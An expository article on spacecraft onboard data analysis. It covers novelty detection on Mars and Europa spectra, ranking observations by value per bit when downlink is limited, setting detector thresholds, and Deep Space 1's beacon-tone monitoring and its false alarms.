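For one test, Wagstaff, Lanza and colleagues divided an orbital infrared image of Mars into 26,500 small patches. Only 18 contained magnesite, a carbonate that forms where there is water. DEMUD typically found its first magnesite patch in about 5 choices, while random choice needed 1,472. A simple ranking by distance from the average spectrum needed 7,227, much worse than chance. The patches farthest from the average were evidently unusual for some reason other than magnesite.

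DEMUD also explains each selection by listing the difference between the observed and predicted value at each wavelength. For the magnesite, the wavelengths with large differences included 2.3 and 2.5 micrometres, where the mineral characteristically absorbs light. In another test, a scientist from the ChemCam team sorted 20 laser spectra into eight rock and mineral types, getting 25% right without DEMUD's explanations and 50% right with them. This was one person looking at the same spectra for the second time, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Still, such an explanation takes very little data to send and shows a busy reviewer where to look.

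### The Europa mineral test

MISE had not yet collected any data when Wagstaff and colleagues tested these methods for Europa Clipper, so they used an infrared image of Europa from Galileo, the NASA probe that orbited Jupiter from 1995 to 2003. They picked a pixel at random and mixed in the laboratory spectrum of a mineral:

new pixel = f × mineral + (1 − f) × old pixel

The mineral fraction f ranged from just above 0 to 1 (pure mineral). Each method then ranked all the pixels in the image, and the researchers recorded the altered pixel's rank, with 0 being first. The table gives the average rank across all fractions in 100 trials. Random choice averaged 317.

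| Mineral | Marked as hydrated | RX | DEMUD | Matched filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | No | 0.19 | 1.4 | 0.00 |
| Olivine | No | 0.45 | 1.9 | 0.02 |
| Rutile | No | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Pyroxene | No | 1.1 | 3.2 | 0.05 |
| Polyhalite | No | 1.6 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Hyalite | Yes | 6.1 | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| Cuprite | No | 11 | 17 | 0.40 |
| Bloedite | Yes | 24 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Epsomite | Yes | 59 | 65 | 3.9 |
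| Chromite | No | 66 | 92 | 5.7 |
| Opal | Yes | 257 | 197 | 32 |
| Ulexite | Yes | 283 | 391 | 34 |

RX usually put sulfur at the top of the list, but it found ulexite only slightly sooner than random choice did. DEMUD ranked ulexite well below where random choice did.

The main reason is that hydrated minerals hold water in their structure, and most of Europa's surface is water ice. Water absorbs infrared light at similar wavelengths in both, so their spectra have much the same shape. Even pure ulexite looked a lot like the rest of the image.

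A small amount of ulexite could even make a pixel look more ordinary. Suppose the pixels average 30% reflectance in some band, one pixel reflects 34%, and ulexite reflects 28%. That pixel starts 4 points from the average. If ulexite makes up half of it, it reflects 31%, which is only 1 point away, and if ulexite fills it, it is 2 points away. A novelty score can therefore fall as the mineral first appears and rise again as its share grows, which explains how a method can do worse than chance.

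The minerals marked as hydrated had a median RX rank of 59, compared with 1.1 for the others, but water doesn't account for every result. Chromite contains no water and ranked at 66, while hydrated hyalite ranked at 6.

This result is awkward for a mission to Europa because hydrated salts are among the materials scientists most want to find there. The composition of the ice can help show whether the ocean underneath is habitable. The matched filter did much better because it compares each pixel with the mineral's spectrum, so it can detect the mineral even when it isn't rare or strange. But the filter was given the exact laboratory spectrum of the right mineral, so Wagstaff and colleagues treat its results as an upper limit on what novelty detection could achieve.

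Some features of the test may have made novelty detection look worse than it would be on Europa Clipper. The Galileo data and the mineral library overlapped only between 2.085 and 2.7 micrometres, while MISE covers 0.8 to 5 micrometres, and minerals that look alike in a narrow range may differ elsewhere. The test also altered one pixel at a time, so DEMUD could not benefit from its main strength, which is avoiding near-duplicates. RX beat it on ten of the twelve minerals.

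In another respect, the test was easier than the real task because it ranked pixels within one image, while the spacecraft would have to choose among whole images. One proposal is to raise the priority of any image that contains a high-scoring pixel. Another is to send only a crop of the area around that pixel.

### Unusual things that nobody wants

Ulexite was important but did not look unusual. The opposite error, flagging something unusual but unimportant, is also common. When Wagstaff, Blaney and colleagues ran DEMUD on another Galileo image, it flagged both an odd patch of Europa's surface and a vertical stripe caused by poor data. Both differed from the rest of the image, and someone had to examine them to decide which was worth studying.

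*Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) compared AEGIS with novelty detection on Curiosity's images. Francis reviewed rocks that Rockster had outlined and listed 108 that the science team might have considered novel or interesting and had not seen on earlier sols. Each method then chose two rocks for each of 28 sols, using only earlier sols to define what was normal. A perfect method would have found 54 of the listed rocks.

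Isolation Forest did best, finding 34 of the novel rocks. It repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a rock as unusual if a few splits separate it from the others. RX and DEMUD each found 32 at their best. AEGIS found 23, fewer than half of the novel rocks, and random choice averaged 14.5. AEGIS beat random choice without looking for novelty, so the two kinds of ranking overlap.

RX's lead over AEGIS depended on how the researchers described the rocks to the software. RX found 32 when it used brightness and shape, but only 21, fewer than AEGIS, when it used seven statistics about brightness. Novelty detection therefore also depends on human judgment, because someone chooses what to measure, though that judgment is harder to notice than in a scene profile.

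Some of the "wrong" choices were reasonable. On sol 1685, several methods chose a rock with the same plate-like layers as the two on Francis's list. It was farther away and partly covered by sand, so the laser would probably have hit the sand, but the novelty score didn't account for that. On sol 1400, some of the chosen "rocks" were groups of rocks that Rockster had mistakenly merged into one outline, which gave them unusual measurements and made them score as novel.

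An image can be novel to a model but not to the ground team. The *VAD4Space* benchmark (2026) uses 477 images from Curiosity's Mastcam, a colour camera on the rover's mast. Models train only on typical geology and then have to distinguish it from novel scenes, which include meteorites, freshly exposed rock and drill tailings. All of these can be scientifically valuable, but drill tailings are powder from the rover's own drilling, and the ground team already knows where the rover drilled.

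### Using both rankings

*Space AI* (2025), a survey of the field, treats ranking by set criteria and novelty detection as complementary because they fail in different ways. Criteria don't cover features that nobody thought to specify, while novelty detection misses important ones that look ordinary. A mission that uses both has to decide how to divide a few laser shots or images between them.

Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues suggest using each method to choose one rock after a drive, so that the rover would measure one that matches the scientists' criteria and one that is novel. This ensures that novelty is always considered, but it uses half the measurements on novelty even where every rock looks the same. If there is time for only one rock, they suggest measuring the best match to the criteria unless another rock's novelty score exceeds a threshold. The ground team would then have to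 decide in advance how novel a rock must be to replace the best match.

AEGIS still ranks targets by criteria. In 2026, NASA JPL listed improvements that would give the team more control over where the source image points, what type of target AEGIS seeks and how the laser samples it. The list does not include novelty detection, which has had more use on Earth. In *Unusual ChemCam Targets Discovered Automatically in Curiosity's First Ninety Sols*, Wagstaff, Lanza and Wiens applied DEMUD to measurements already on the ground. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (2021) concerns Curiosity's daily planning, in which the team has about ten hours to analyse new data and send commands.

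A false alarm from software on the ground uses no radio time or laser shots, but that software can examine only the data the spacecraft has sent.

Wronkiewicz and colleagues worked on a case where most of the data would have to stay on board. Their Ocean Worlds Life Surveyor is a prototype set of instruments for finding microscopic life in water. One minute of video from one of its microscopes would use the entire data budget for the surface phase of Enceladus Orbilander, a proposed mission to Saturn's moon Enceladus. The researchers propose ranking observations based on the scientists' stated targets, the diversity of the observations, and the data already sent. For example, if scientists have asked for signs of movement, a video of swimming cells would rank high, but a tenth similar video might rank below something different.

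They also want the spacecraft to send enough information about the remaining observations for people to request specific ones, and those requests would go to the front of the queue. Scientists could then ask for a second or third example of something that a diversity rule had pushed down the list. This would work only if the spacecraft still had the data and scientists saw some reason in its summary to ask for it.

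## Setting thresholds when the link is full

After observations are ranked, someone still has to decide how many to send. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a scientist's time, and when the radio link is full, it also keeps another observation on the spacecraft, perhaps permanently.

### Europa Clipper's data budget

Europa Clipper will orbit Jupiter about once every 14 days and pass briefly through the intense radiation around Europa. It will collect most of its data in the four hours around closest approach and spend about ten days sending it to Earth. Wagstaff and colleagues expect each flyby to return about 100 gigabits, an average of roughly 116 kilobits per second. The spacecraft can store 550 gigabits and, according to Cangahuala and colleagues, can run all its instruments at once.

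One image from MISE, the infrared spectrometer, takes up 527 megabits. The link allows three to eight of these images per flyby, which use 1.6 to 4.2 gigabits, and the other instruments must share the remaining capacity.

Wagstaff and colleagues proposed a way to share the link. People give every observation a default priority before the flyby, and afterwards onboard software examines the data and may raise or lower that priority. For example, it could move an image of an erupting plume to the front of the queue and an image spoiled by radiation to the back. The spacecraft keeps its observations in priority bins and empties them in an order set by a table, which the ground team can rewrite by command at any time.

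The researchers would run this software on the main computer instead of inside each instrument. The main computer can combine findings from different instruments, so a warm patch in the heat camera's data could raise the priority of a MISE image of the same place. But the instruments will already have stored their data in fragments, in a format not designed for onboard analysis.

There is no sign that the mission has adopted the scheme. Before the launch, Meghan Bartels reported in Space.com's *An Algorithm May Be the 1st Thing to See Europa Clipper's Coolest Discoveries* that the software was not a formal part of the mission and might never fly. *Responsive Onboard Science for the Europa Clipper Mission* (Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues, 2020) describes tests on a processor similar to the spacecraft's. The detectors for heat and for changes in the charged particles around Europa ran well.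 RX, the novelty detector for MISE, needed about 35 minutes per image and too much memory, and its results were vulnerable to the radiation expected at Jupiter. The team was still looking for a way to get its work into the flight software.

Roth et al. (2025), in *Plume Activity on Europa*, describe the mission's strategy for finding plumes, which doesn't include an onboard plume detector. They expect that a confirmed plume could change the downlink priorities, but confirming one would probably take several kinds of evidence, which scientists would have to weigh on Earth. When an ice grain strikes the gas analyser MASPEX, the instrument's software automatically switches to measurements suited to ice and then back again. This changes what MASPEX records, but not the order in which the spacecraft sends the data.

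The mission could still upload ranking software before or after it reaches Jupiter in 2030. Wagstaff and colleagues would leave it off for the first flyby anyway, so they could test it on real images of Europa before turning it on.

### Value per bit

Suppose the link can carry C bits before the next flyby. Each observation has a probability p of showing something valuable, a value v if it does, and a size s in bits. Its expected value is p × v. The best use of the link is the set of observations with the highest total expected value that fits into C bits, and there is a simple way to find it:

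priority = p × v / s

The spacecraft sends observations in order of priority until it runs out of room. This maximizes the total expected value only if priority means expected value per bit. Under any other order, the spacecraft might send observation A and leave out B even though B offers more expected value per bit. Replacing some of A's bits with the same number of B's would then raise the total.

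For example, a 527-megabit spectral image might have a 30% chance of showing something worth 10 points. Its expected value is 3 points, or about 0.006 per megabit. A 20-megabit camera image with a 5% chance of showing something equally valuable has an expected value of 0.5 points, or 0.025 per megabit. The spacecraft should send the camera image first, even though it is less likely to show something valuable.

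When the link is full, the threshold is the priority of the last observation that fits. It depends on the link's capacity and on everything else in the queue, so engineers can't choose it by studying the detector alone. If an antenna on Earth breaks down and the link's capacity falls by half, the threshold rises, even though the images and the detector haven't changed.

When the link has spare capacity, the usual rule is to flag an observation if the expected harm from missing it exceeds the expected harm from a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being important. When the link is full, this rule can flag far more observations than will fit, and it provides no way to choose among them.

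Ranking by value per bit can go wrong when observations are large compared with the link's capacity. Suppose the link has room for 1,000 megabits. One observation is worth 7 points and takes up 600 megabits, and two others are each worth 5 points and take up 500 megabits. The first has the most value per bit, but sending it leaves too little room for either of the others. Sending the other two would earn 10 points instead of 7. The rule also assumes that values add up, which is not true of ten nearly identical pictures, as the novelty scores in the previous section showed.

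The hardest part is agreeing on v. *In-situ Science Data Analysis and Curation for the Europa Lander Mission Concept* (Marchetti, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype that calculates a "science value" for simulated data from a possible lander. For a chemical analysis, the value depends on how strongly the signals stand out from the noise and how closely they match a library of known signs of life. Scientists still have to decide how much a sign of life is worth compared with, say, a tremor in the ice.

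### Ten plumes in a thousand images

A full link changes what makes a good detector. In a hypothetical case, a spacecraft takes 1,000 images of the same size, 10 of which show a plume, but it can send only 50. If it picks them at random, it will send an average of 0.5 plume images.

Now suppose a detector flags 80% of the plume images and 10% of the others. It finds 8 plumes and raises false alarms on 99 of the 990 other images. The spacecraft then has 107 flagged images but can send only 50. If it chooses among them at random, it will send about 3.7 of the 8 plumes on average (8 × 50/107). That is more than seven times as many as without the detector, but fewer than half of those the detector found.

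The table compares this detector with alternatives and adds a wider link with room for 200 images. The spacecraft fills any space left after the flagged images with random unflagged ones.

| Plumes flagged | Other images flagged | Plumes that arrive, room for 50 | Plumes that arrive, room for 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | No detector | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 10% | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| 100% | 10% | 4.6 | 10 |
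| 80% | 5% | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| 60% | 2% | 6.1 | 6.7 |

With room for 50 images, catching every plume adds less than one to the number of plumes that arrive, while halving the false alarms adds more than three. Even the cautious detector in the last row, which misses four plumes in ten, does much better than the original. With room for 200, the ranking changes, and the cautious detector does worst.

A team could get both the 80% detector and the 60% one from the same software by changing its threshold, with a strict setting for the narrow link and a loose one for the wide link. Better still, the software could keep each image's score instead of reducing it to a yes or no, and send the highest-scoring images first.

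### A fixed limit for heat

Europa Clipper's heat camera, E-THEMIS, will look for warm patches where material may have risen from below. The proposed detector converts each raw reading into an approximate temperature and flags any pixel above 140 kelvins (about −133 °C). Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Susceptibility of Europa Clipper Onboard Thermal Anomaly Detection to Radiation* that this threshold is three standard deviations above the warmest background in their model of Europa. In their simulation, every pixel above the threshold was therefore a real warm patch.

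Avoiding all false alarms means the detector misses some patches. According to Wagstaff and colleagues, it could detect a patch at 170 kelvins, like the warm fractures on Enceladus, even if the patch filled only about 20% of a pixel, or about 40 square kilometres when seen from 50,000 kilometres away. It could miss a smaller or cooler patch.

The threshold is least sensitive on the night side. Roth et al. give a background of about 90 kelvins for the coldest part of the night and about 130 for the warmest part of the day. In the coldest areas, the detector would ignore a patch at 120 kelvins, even though it would be about 30 kelvins warmer than its surroundings. The camera can measure temperature to within about 2 kelvins, so the miss would be due to the threshold. A threshold that followed the expected local temperature could catch such a patch. Wagstaff and colleagues suggest a related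 improvement: taking the surrounding pixels into account.

Doran and colleagues also tested what happens when radiation flips bits in the computer's memory and makes a cold pixel look hot. They limited the detector to ten reported pixels in each infrared band. If there was one real hot pixel and radiation added three false ones, the detector could report all four. If there were ten real ones, each false one took the place of a real one.

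The detector tolerated bit flips at about 100 million times the expected rate, but the tests covered only memory errors while the program was running. Radiation can also strike the camera's sensor and create false readings before the computer receives them. The absence of false alarms also depends on the model of Europa's surface being right, which is another reason to start with a flyby during which the software changes nothing.

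### A moving limit for plumes

Brightness is harder to judge than temperature because it changes with the exposure and the camera. In *Automatic Plume Detection for the Europa Imaging System*, Doran, Wagstaff and colleagues therefore derive a separate brightness threshold from each image.

The software finds sharp edges in the image and fits a circle to them, which should match the moon's outline. It then divides a ring around the moon, from 1% to 20% of the moon's radius above the surface, into 1,024 sectors and flags those whose average brightness is far above the median. The threshold depends on how much the sectors vary in brightness, measured by the range that contains the middle half of them, so it is higher for a noisy image than for a clean one.

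The researchers tried this on 308 images of moons and Mercury, 112 of which showed plumes. They measured performance by the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. This area equals the chance that a random image with a plume scores higher than a random image without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The moving limit reached 0.77, while a fixed limit reached only 0.52.

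The detector in the invented case was better than this, since one that catches 80% of plumes with 10% false alarms would have an area of about 0.85 or more. The real detector would also face a harder task at Europa. More than a third of the test images contained plumes, all on Io or Enceladus. None of the 22 images of Europa did, and nobody has yet confirmed that Europa has plumes.

Many of the misses came from the first step. If the software cannot find the moon's outline, it has nowhere to look for a plume and reports none. This often happens when the Sun is almost behind the moon and only a thin crescent is bright. But this is also the lighting that Roth et al. describe as the most promising for finding plumes, because tiny ice grains scatter sunlight forward.

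Small plumes would also be hard to detect. On Europa, the ring would start about 16 kilometres above the surface and extend beyond 300. A plume 25 kilometres high, which Roth et al. consider possible, would fill only about 3% of the height of its sector, so averaging would dilute its light. A thinner ring closer to the surface would help, but it would be more sensitive to small errors in the fitted circle.

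### Dust devils and clouds

A detector can also use pictures of the same scene taken at different times as its baseline. NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, carried a detector called WATCH, which Doran and colleagues cite as a precedent for their work on Europa Clipper. It found dust devils by comparing pictures of the same view and looking for changes, since the landscape stays still. The rover could then send the pictures with dust devils first, instead of a long series that mostly showed an empty plain. The threshold had to be low enough to catch faint dust but high enough to ignore camera noise.

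In 2025, JPL tested a way to avoid recording poor data. CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite in Earth orbit, tilted forward to photograph the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. Onboard software checked the image for clouds and had less than 90 seconds to decide whether to take the main picture as the satellite passed over that ground.

This saves storage as well as radio time, but a false alarm does more harm than it would in a downlink queue. If the software mistakes bright sand for cloud, the spacecraft never takes the main picture, so nobody can ask for it later. The forward-looking image is the only evidence of the mistake, so a mission would need to keep at least some of those images to learn how often it happens.

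### Earth Observing-1's hundredfold gain

Sherwood and colleagues report that the Earth Observing-1 satellite acquired 97,350 megabytes in its autonomous observations of volcanoes, ice and floods but sent only 837 to Earth.

| Subject | Acquired (MB) | Sent down (MB) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 | 294 | 115 times |
| Ice | 38,100 | 304 | 125 times |
| Floods | 25,500 | 239 | 107 times |
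| Total | 97,350 | 837 | 116 times |

The team had aimed for a tenfold reduction, and it describes the result as a more than 100-fold increase in science return per unit of data sent down.

That claim assumes that the other 96,513 megabytes were worthless. If the 837 megabytes had contained only half of what scientists wanted, the value per megabyte would still have risen 58-fold, even though the other half would have been lost. The gain in total science depends on the value of the data the satellite discarded and how it used the capacity it saved, and the table includes neither.

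Sherwood and colleagues also estimate the gain in dollars. They start with paid images worth $2.4 million a year and assume that the software multiplied the science tenfold, which they consider conservative. This adds $21.6 million a year. But they treat a saving in data as though it had produced ten times as many images that someone would pay for.

JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* (2005) estimates that clouds hide more than half of the surface at middle latitudes at any time. A satellite that discards cloudy images and photographs something else instead can double its number of usable images. Few scientists studying the ground would miss the discarded ones.

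The detectors could still be wrong. In ground tests, cloud or heavy smoke sometimes made the flood detector fail, a particular problem because floods often come with cloudy weather.

The team addressed this problem in its first cloud tests by having the software run a dummy command instead of deleting cloudy images, so the team could download the images and check the detector's verdicts. The formal test of onboard selection was less demanding. It required the satellite to keep or discard data according to the detector's verdict five times, so a detector that was often wrong could have passed.

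### Four ways to treat rejected data

Deletion frees storage and radio time, but any useful data deleted by mistake cannot be recovered. It suits data that are almost certainly useless, such as an image full of cloud, especially when the spacecraft can soon repeat the observation.

Delay is safer while there is storage to spare. Suppose Europa Clipper collected 200 gigabits on each flyby and sent 100. The backlog would grow by 100 gigabits each time, and the 550-gigabit store would overflow on the fifth flyby, eight weeks after the first. Someone would then have to choose what to delete, though by then scientists would have seen data from four flybys. Radiation may also damage stored data. Even if the data survive, delay can waste a discovery, because people who learn of a warm patch two weeks late may be unable to include it in the plan for the next flyby.

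Thumbnails and summaries let people see a little of everything. Operators of Earth Observing-1 could guarantee only 20 kilobytes of summary per contact, but contacts came about every three hours, so scientists could quickly learn what the satellite had detected.

Suppose a thumbnail of each of the thousand images takes up 1% of the space of the full image. The thumbnails would together use the space of 10 full images and leave room for 40. About 3.0 plumes would then arrive in full instead of 3.7, but people could look for the other seven in the thumbnails and request the full images, if the spacecraft still had them. However, a thumbnail of that size turns each block of 10 by 10 pixels into one, so a faint plume a few pixels high could vanish.

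Marchetti and colleagues measured a similar trade-off. They reduced 62 megabytes of simulated instrument data in two ways, keeping either the interesting parts or only summary figures. They estimated the remaining value from how much of the original information survived.

| Amount of interesting content | Interesting parts only | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| High | 43 MB, 72% of the value | 1 MB, 6% of the value |
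| Medium | 9.5 MB, 38% of the value | 0.08 MB, 2% of the value |
| Low | 2.4 MB, 11% of the value | 0.01 MB, 0.9% of the value |

For the richest data, a one-megabyte summary keeps 6% of the value, while the full version delivers about 1.6% per megabyte. A spacecraft that ranked data by value per bit would therefore send summaries of everything first and use the remaining space for fuller versions. But a summary includes only the features its designers chose, so it is unlikely to reveal something nobody expected.

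The fourth option is to send a random sample of the rejected data in full. It is the only one of the four that gives an unbiased estimate of how often the software rejects something important. If the spacecraft in the invented case gave 5 of its 50 places to random rejects, the number of plumes arriving would fall only from 3.7 to about 3.4.

### What a random sample can reveal

Random samples are good at exposing common mistakes. If 10% of the rejected images contained plumes, a sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

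Rare mistakes are much harder to find. If a fraction m of the rejects are misses, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − m)ⁿ. Suppose the spacecraft sends five random rejects after each of 46 flybys, the number planned in 2019. That makes 230 images. If none of them shows a plume, the largest m that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence, comes from

(1 − m)²³⁰ = 0.05

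which gives m ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

That is less reassuring when compared with the number of plumes. In the invented case, the detector rejects 893 images per flyby, and 2 of them (0.2%) contain plumes. A sample of 230 rejects would include no plumes about 60% of the time. Even if the detector failed completely and rejected all 10 plumes on every flyby, plumes would make up only 1.1% of the rejects, and the sample would still have about an 8% chance of including none.

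An empty sample is therefore some evidence that the detector works at all, but only weak evidence of how well it works. If the detector caught 60% of plumes instead of 80%, the chance of an empty sample would fall only from about 60% to 36%. The 1.3% is the share of rejected images that contain plumes, which is easily confused with the share of plumes that the detector rejects, here 20%.

A mission can get more from the same number of images by sampling where misses are likely, such as among images that scored just below the threshold. For the plume detector, images in which the software could not find the moon's outline are also a good choice, because it gives them no useful score. A few of the images should still be random rejects, since the worst misses may have scored far below the threshold.

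The team can also measure misses directly by adding artificial plumes to real images and counting how many the detector misses. The team doesn't have to wait for real plumes, and the test uses no extra radio time if they run it on Earth. But the result is only as reliable as the artificial plumes are realistic, and for a moon where nobody has confirmed a plume, the team would have to guess what one looks like.

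## Signalling how urgently help is needed

Ranking and thresholds determine what people see during a contact, but sometimes a spacecraft needs a contact that nobody has scheduled. Teams have traditionally dealt with this by checking on the spacecraft often. In *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues describe teams that downloaded data daily or several times a week and paid engineers to study it, although most of it showed a healthy spacecraft.

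In 1999, Deep Space 1 tested an alternative that engineers had devised to make a Pluto mission affordable. The spacecraft would check its own condition and send one of four radio tones to show how soon it needed contact. The ground team would book a large antenna and download data only if the tone indicated a need for it.

### Four tones and four responses

In *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, DeCoste, Finley and colleagues define the tones and give examples of what would trigger them. The response times of a month and a week are illustrations from JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations*, and each mission could set its own.

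| Tone | Condition of the spacecraft | Example | What the ground team should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working | None needed | Nothing |
| Interesting | Something unusual but not urgent has happened | A device reset itself after a radiation error | Make contact when convenient, perhaps within a month |
| Important | The spacecraft could get worse or lose data | The memory is nearly full | Make contact within a set time, perhaps a week |
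| Urgent | A critical part has failed and the spacecraft cannot recover alone | The mount that steers the ion engine is stuck | Make contact immediately |

The same event could trigger different tones at different times. Sherwood and colleagues point out that an unexpected reset early in a mission might be urgent because nobody understands its consequences yet. A year later, engineers might know that the same reset is harmless and reclassify it as interesting by editing a table stored on the spacecraft.

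The radio sent each message as a pair of signals, one on either side of its central frequency, and their distance from the centre (20, 25, 30 or 35 kilohertz) identified the tone. The receiver could add up the signal for as long as 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which let a fairly small antenna pick up a very weak tone. Henry Hotz, an engineer on the project, explains in Science@NASA's *Tones from Deep Space* (2007) that if a receiver misses part of a data stream, that part is lost, but any part of a tone reveals its frequency and therefore the whole message.

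Deep Space 1 sent its tone only at scheduled times, for about half an hour, because transmitting took power away from the ion engine. Even an urgent tone would have had to wait for the next scheduled time.

### A command to the ground team

The tone's designers treated it as a command from the spacecraft to the people on the ground. They warned against thinking of it as a very small amount of telemetry, the data a spacecraft sends about its own condition. DeCoste and colleagues argue that if a tone is telemetry, it is easy to justify adding a little more, such as the battery temperature and then the fuel pressure. Each addition would need a stronger signal or a longer contact, and somebody would have to study the results, so the team would soon be back to routine downloads.

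A command only has to indicate how soon the team should act. Sanchez Net, Richards and colleagues (2023) make the same argument for a later system in *A Demand Access System for Deep Space Operations*. They use the term "data tantalization" for the temptation to ask for more information, and think that having only a few tones protects against it.

The details come once the team has made contact through a large antenna. Deep Space 1 could not send everything it had recorded since the last contact, so its software prepared a summary and sent the most important parts first:

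1. An overview of events since the last contact, such as alarms and changes of mode.
2. Detailed records of each "episode", a period when a reading went outside its limits. These included readings from related sensors and from the minutes before the episode began.
3. Occasional snapshots of all the sensors, to fill in the gaps between episodes.
4. Data that engineers had requested in advance, for example on a planned manoeuvre.

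The designers wanted the whole summary to fit into one contact of four to eight hours. If the contact ended early, the team would lose the least important data.

### Why healthy spacecraft also send a tone

The planners of SIRTF, the infrared space telescope that NASA later renamed Spitzer, considered a scheme that needed fewer transmissions and only one tone. They intended to contact the telescope every 12 hours and to listen for a call for help every two hours. If the telescope was in trouble, it would turn towards Earth and transmit; otherwise it would carry on observing and send nothing.

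This scheme could have cut the time before anyone noticed a problem from 12 hours to two, without any change to the telescope. But if the antenna received nothing, the team could not tell whether the telescope was healthy or too badly damaged to call. A fault in the power supply, the radio or the pointing system may both require help and prevent the call. The scheme was tolerable only because a regular contact would show which was the case within 12 hours.

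When a healthy spacecraft has to send a nominal tone at a known time, silence becomes a warning, though an ambiguous one. On Deep Space 1, silence could mean the tone system was off, the antenna was not pointing at Earth, or a fault had stopped the transmission. The cause could also be on the ground. High winds halted the receiving antenna several times during one test, and in another the spacecraft began transmitting before it had risen above the antenna's horizon.

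Sherwood and colleagues recommend considering the time since the last tone and the history of earlier ones. Suppose the ground detects a healthy spacecraft's tone 95% of the time, the minimum the experiment's designers aimed for. It will then miss one tone in 20 for harmless reasons. If the misses are independent, two in a row will happen by chance once in 400 times, and three in a row once in 8,000. A broken antenna could easily cause three misses in a row, though, so a team that hears nothing should also listen with a different antenna.

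Regular tones were especially useful to Deep Space 1 because of its ion engine, which pushed very gently for months. Losing more than a few weeks of thrust would have made the spacecraft miss its target asteroid. With weekly contacts, an engine shutdown could go unnoticed for a week, but a tone between contacts could reveal it within a few days.

### False alarms on Deep Space 1

The team switched on the software that monitored the spacecraft's sensors on 19 February 1999. They had set each sensor's limits just outside its highest and lowest readings since launch. Several readings fell outside their limits almost immediately, but nothing was wrong with the spacecraft. The team had written many of the limits in engineering units, such as degrees, while the onboard system stored much of the data as raw sensor numbers.

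The team corrected the units and tried again on 8 March. This attempt set off fewer alarms, but some sensors that could produce only values from 0 to 255 showed negative readings. A bug elsewhere in the flight software treated these values as numbers from −128 to 127, so any reading of 128 or more came out 256 too low. A reading of 200, for example, became −56.

For some sensors, the team could subtract 256 from the limits too. But this did not work for sensors whose normal range crossed 128. A sensor that normally read between 100 and 150 now had healthy readings in two separate ranges, 100 to 127 and −128 to −106, and no single pair of limits could cover both. The team had to write new software to get around the bug.

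When monitoring restarted on 22 March, a third kind of false alarm appeared. As Deep Space 1 moved away from the Sun, its temperature readings gradually fell below limits based on the warmer months after launch, so the team lowered the limits.

Spacecraft engineers supplied new limits for the next version of the software, which started on 15 June, but false alarms continued. Some occurred when the spacecraft turned to photograph several targets in succession for navigation, which changed the sunlight on its surfaces and moved temperature and power readings outside their cruising range. The engineers confirmed that this was expected. The monitoring software also took readings once a second, far more often than they appeared in the data sent to Earth, so it detected brief peaks that the engineers had never seen. Fault protection had recorded the same peaks, so they were real, but they did not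 need attention.

More testing before launch might have revealed some of these problems. A redesign of the flight software had left little time for it, so the team had checked only that the experiment would not interfere with anything else.

### Limits that change with the activity

Ground teams commonly reduce false alarms by widening the alarm limits until they cover everything the spacecraft normally does. But a temperature that is normal during a turn may be a sign of trouble during quiet cruising, and with wide limits it would not trigger an alarm.

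Deep Space 1's software could instead use different limits for cruising, transmitting data, running the ion engine, manoeuvring and standby. It worked out what the spacecraft was doing, then looked up the limits for that activity. For example, it could ignore the ion engine's sensors while the engine was off, or allow faster rotation during a manoeuvre.

This only works if the software identifies the activity correctly. It originally recognized a manoeuvre only while the thrusters were firing to change the spacecraft's speed, so it applied the cruising limits to navigation turns. In early September, the team broadened the definition to include those turns and the time the spacecraft needed to settle afterwards. This should have removed many of the false alarms, but the software would then report a real fault during a turn only if it exceeded the wider limits.

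The experimenters also had difficulty getting the limits. When they asked the spacecraft engineers, they generally received a single set and were told to use it for every activity. DeCoste and colleagues recommend introducing engineers to the system early in mission design and using it during spacecraft testing.

#### Learned limits

The experiment also tried limits that a statistical model learned from examples of normal data. The system, called ELMER (Envelope Learning and Monitoring using Error Relaxation), predicted the upper and lower limits for a reading at each moment, taking other sensors into account. For Deep Space 1, the team trained it on the ground and uploaded the results.

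When the team ran ELMER on 81 days of recorded data, its limits closely followed the slow drift in the solar panels' temperature. The fixed limits were so wide that they would not have fitted on the same chart. In another ground test, ELMER detected a heater that had switched on unexpectedly when the solar panels turned away from the Sun, although nobody had set it up to look for such an event.

On the spacecraft itself, memory was so limited that ELMER could monitor only 10 sensors, all for temperature. Its limits were exceeded three times during the main mission. Two were false alarms during navigation turns, and the team had not explained the third when it wrote its report. The limits were based on data from the first four months of flight, and the team hoped that training on later data would prevent similar mistakes.

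Three alarms are too few to show whether learned limits are better than fixed ones. The team also did not let ELMER affect the spacecraft's behaviour. It could influence the summaries, but fault protection used only fixed limits.

### The cost of a separate fault detector

In the original design, Deep Space 1's fault protection would have chosen the tones. A redesign about 18 months before launch separated fault protection from the tone software. Entering standby mode, the spacecraft's version of safe mode, was then supposed to trigger the urgent tone, while the tone software chose among the other tones using its own limits.

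Keeping the tone software separate from fault protection let the experimenters monitor any sensors they chose. But the tone software mostly checked whether individual readings were too high or too low. Its assessment of the spacecraft's health was therefore cruder than that of fault protection, which was already running on the same computer and could combine several readings before deciding what had gone wrong.

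Separate checks are useful for preventing damage, as on Earth Observing-1, but separating the tone software from fault protection caused problems in reporting faults. If the two programs define faults differently, the summary may leave out the data engineers need to understand a fault. DeCoste and colleagues advise future missions to integrate the two fully.

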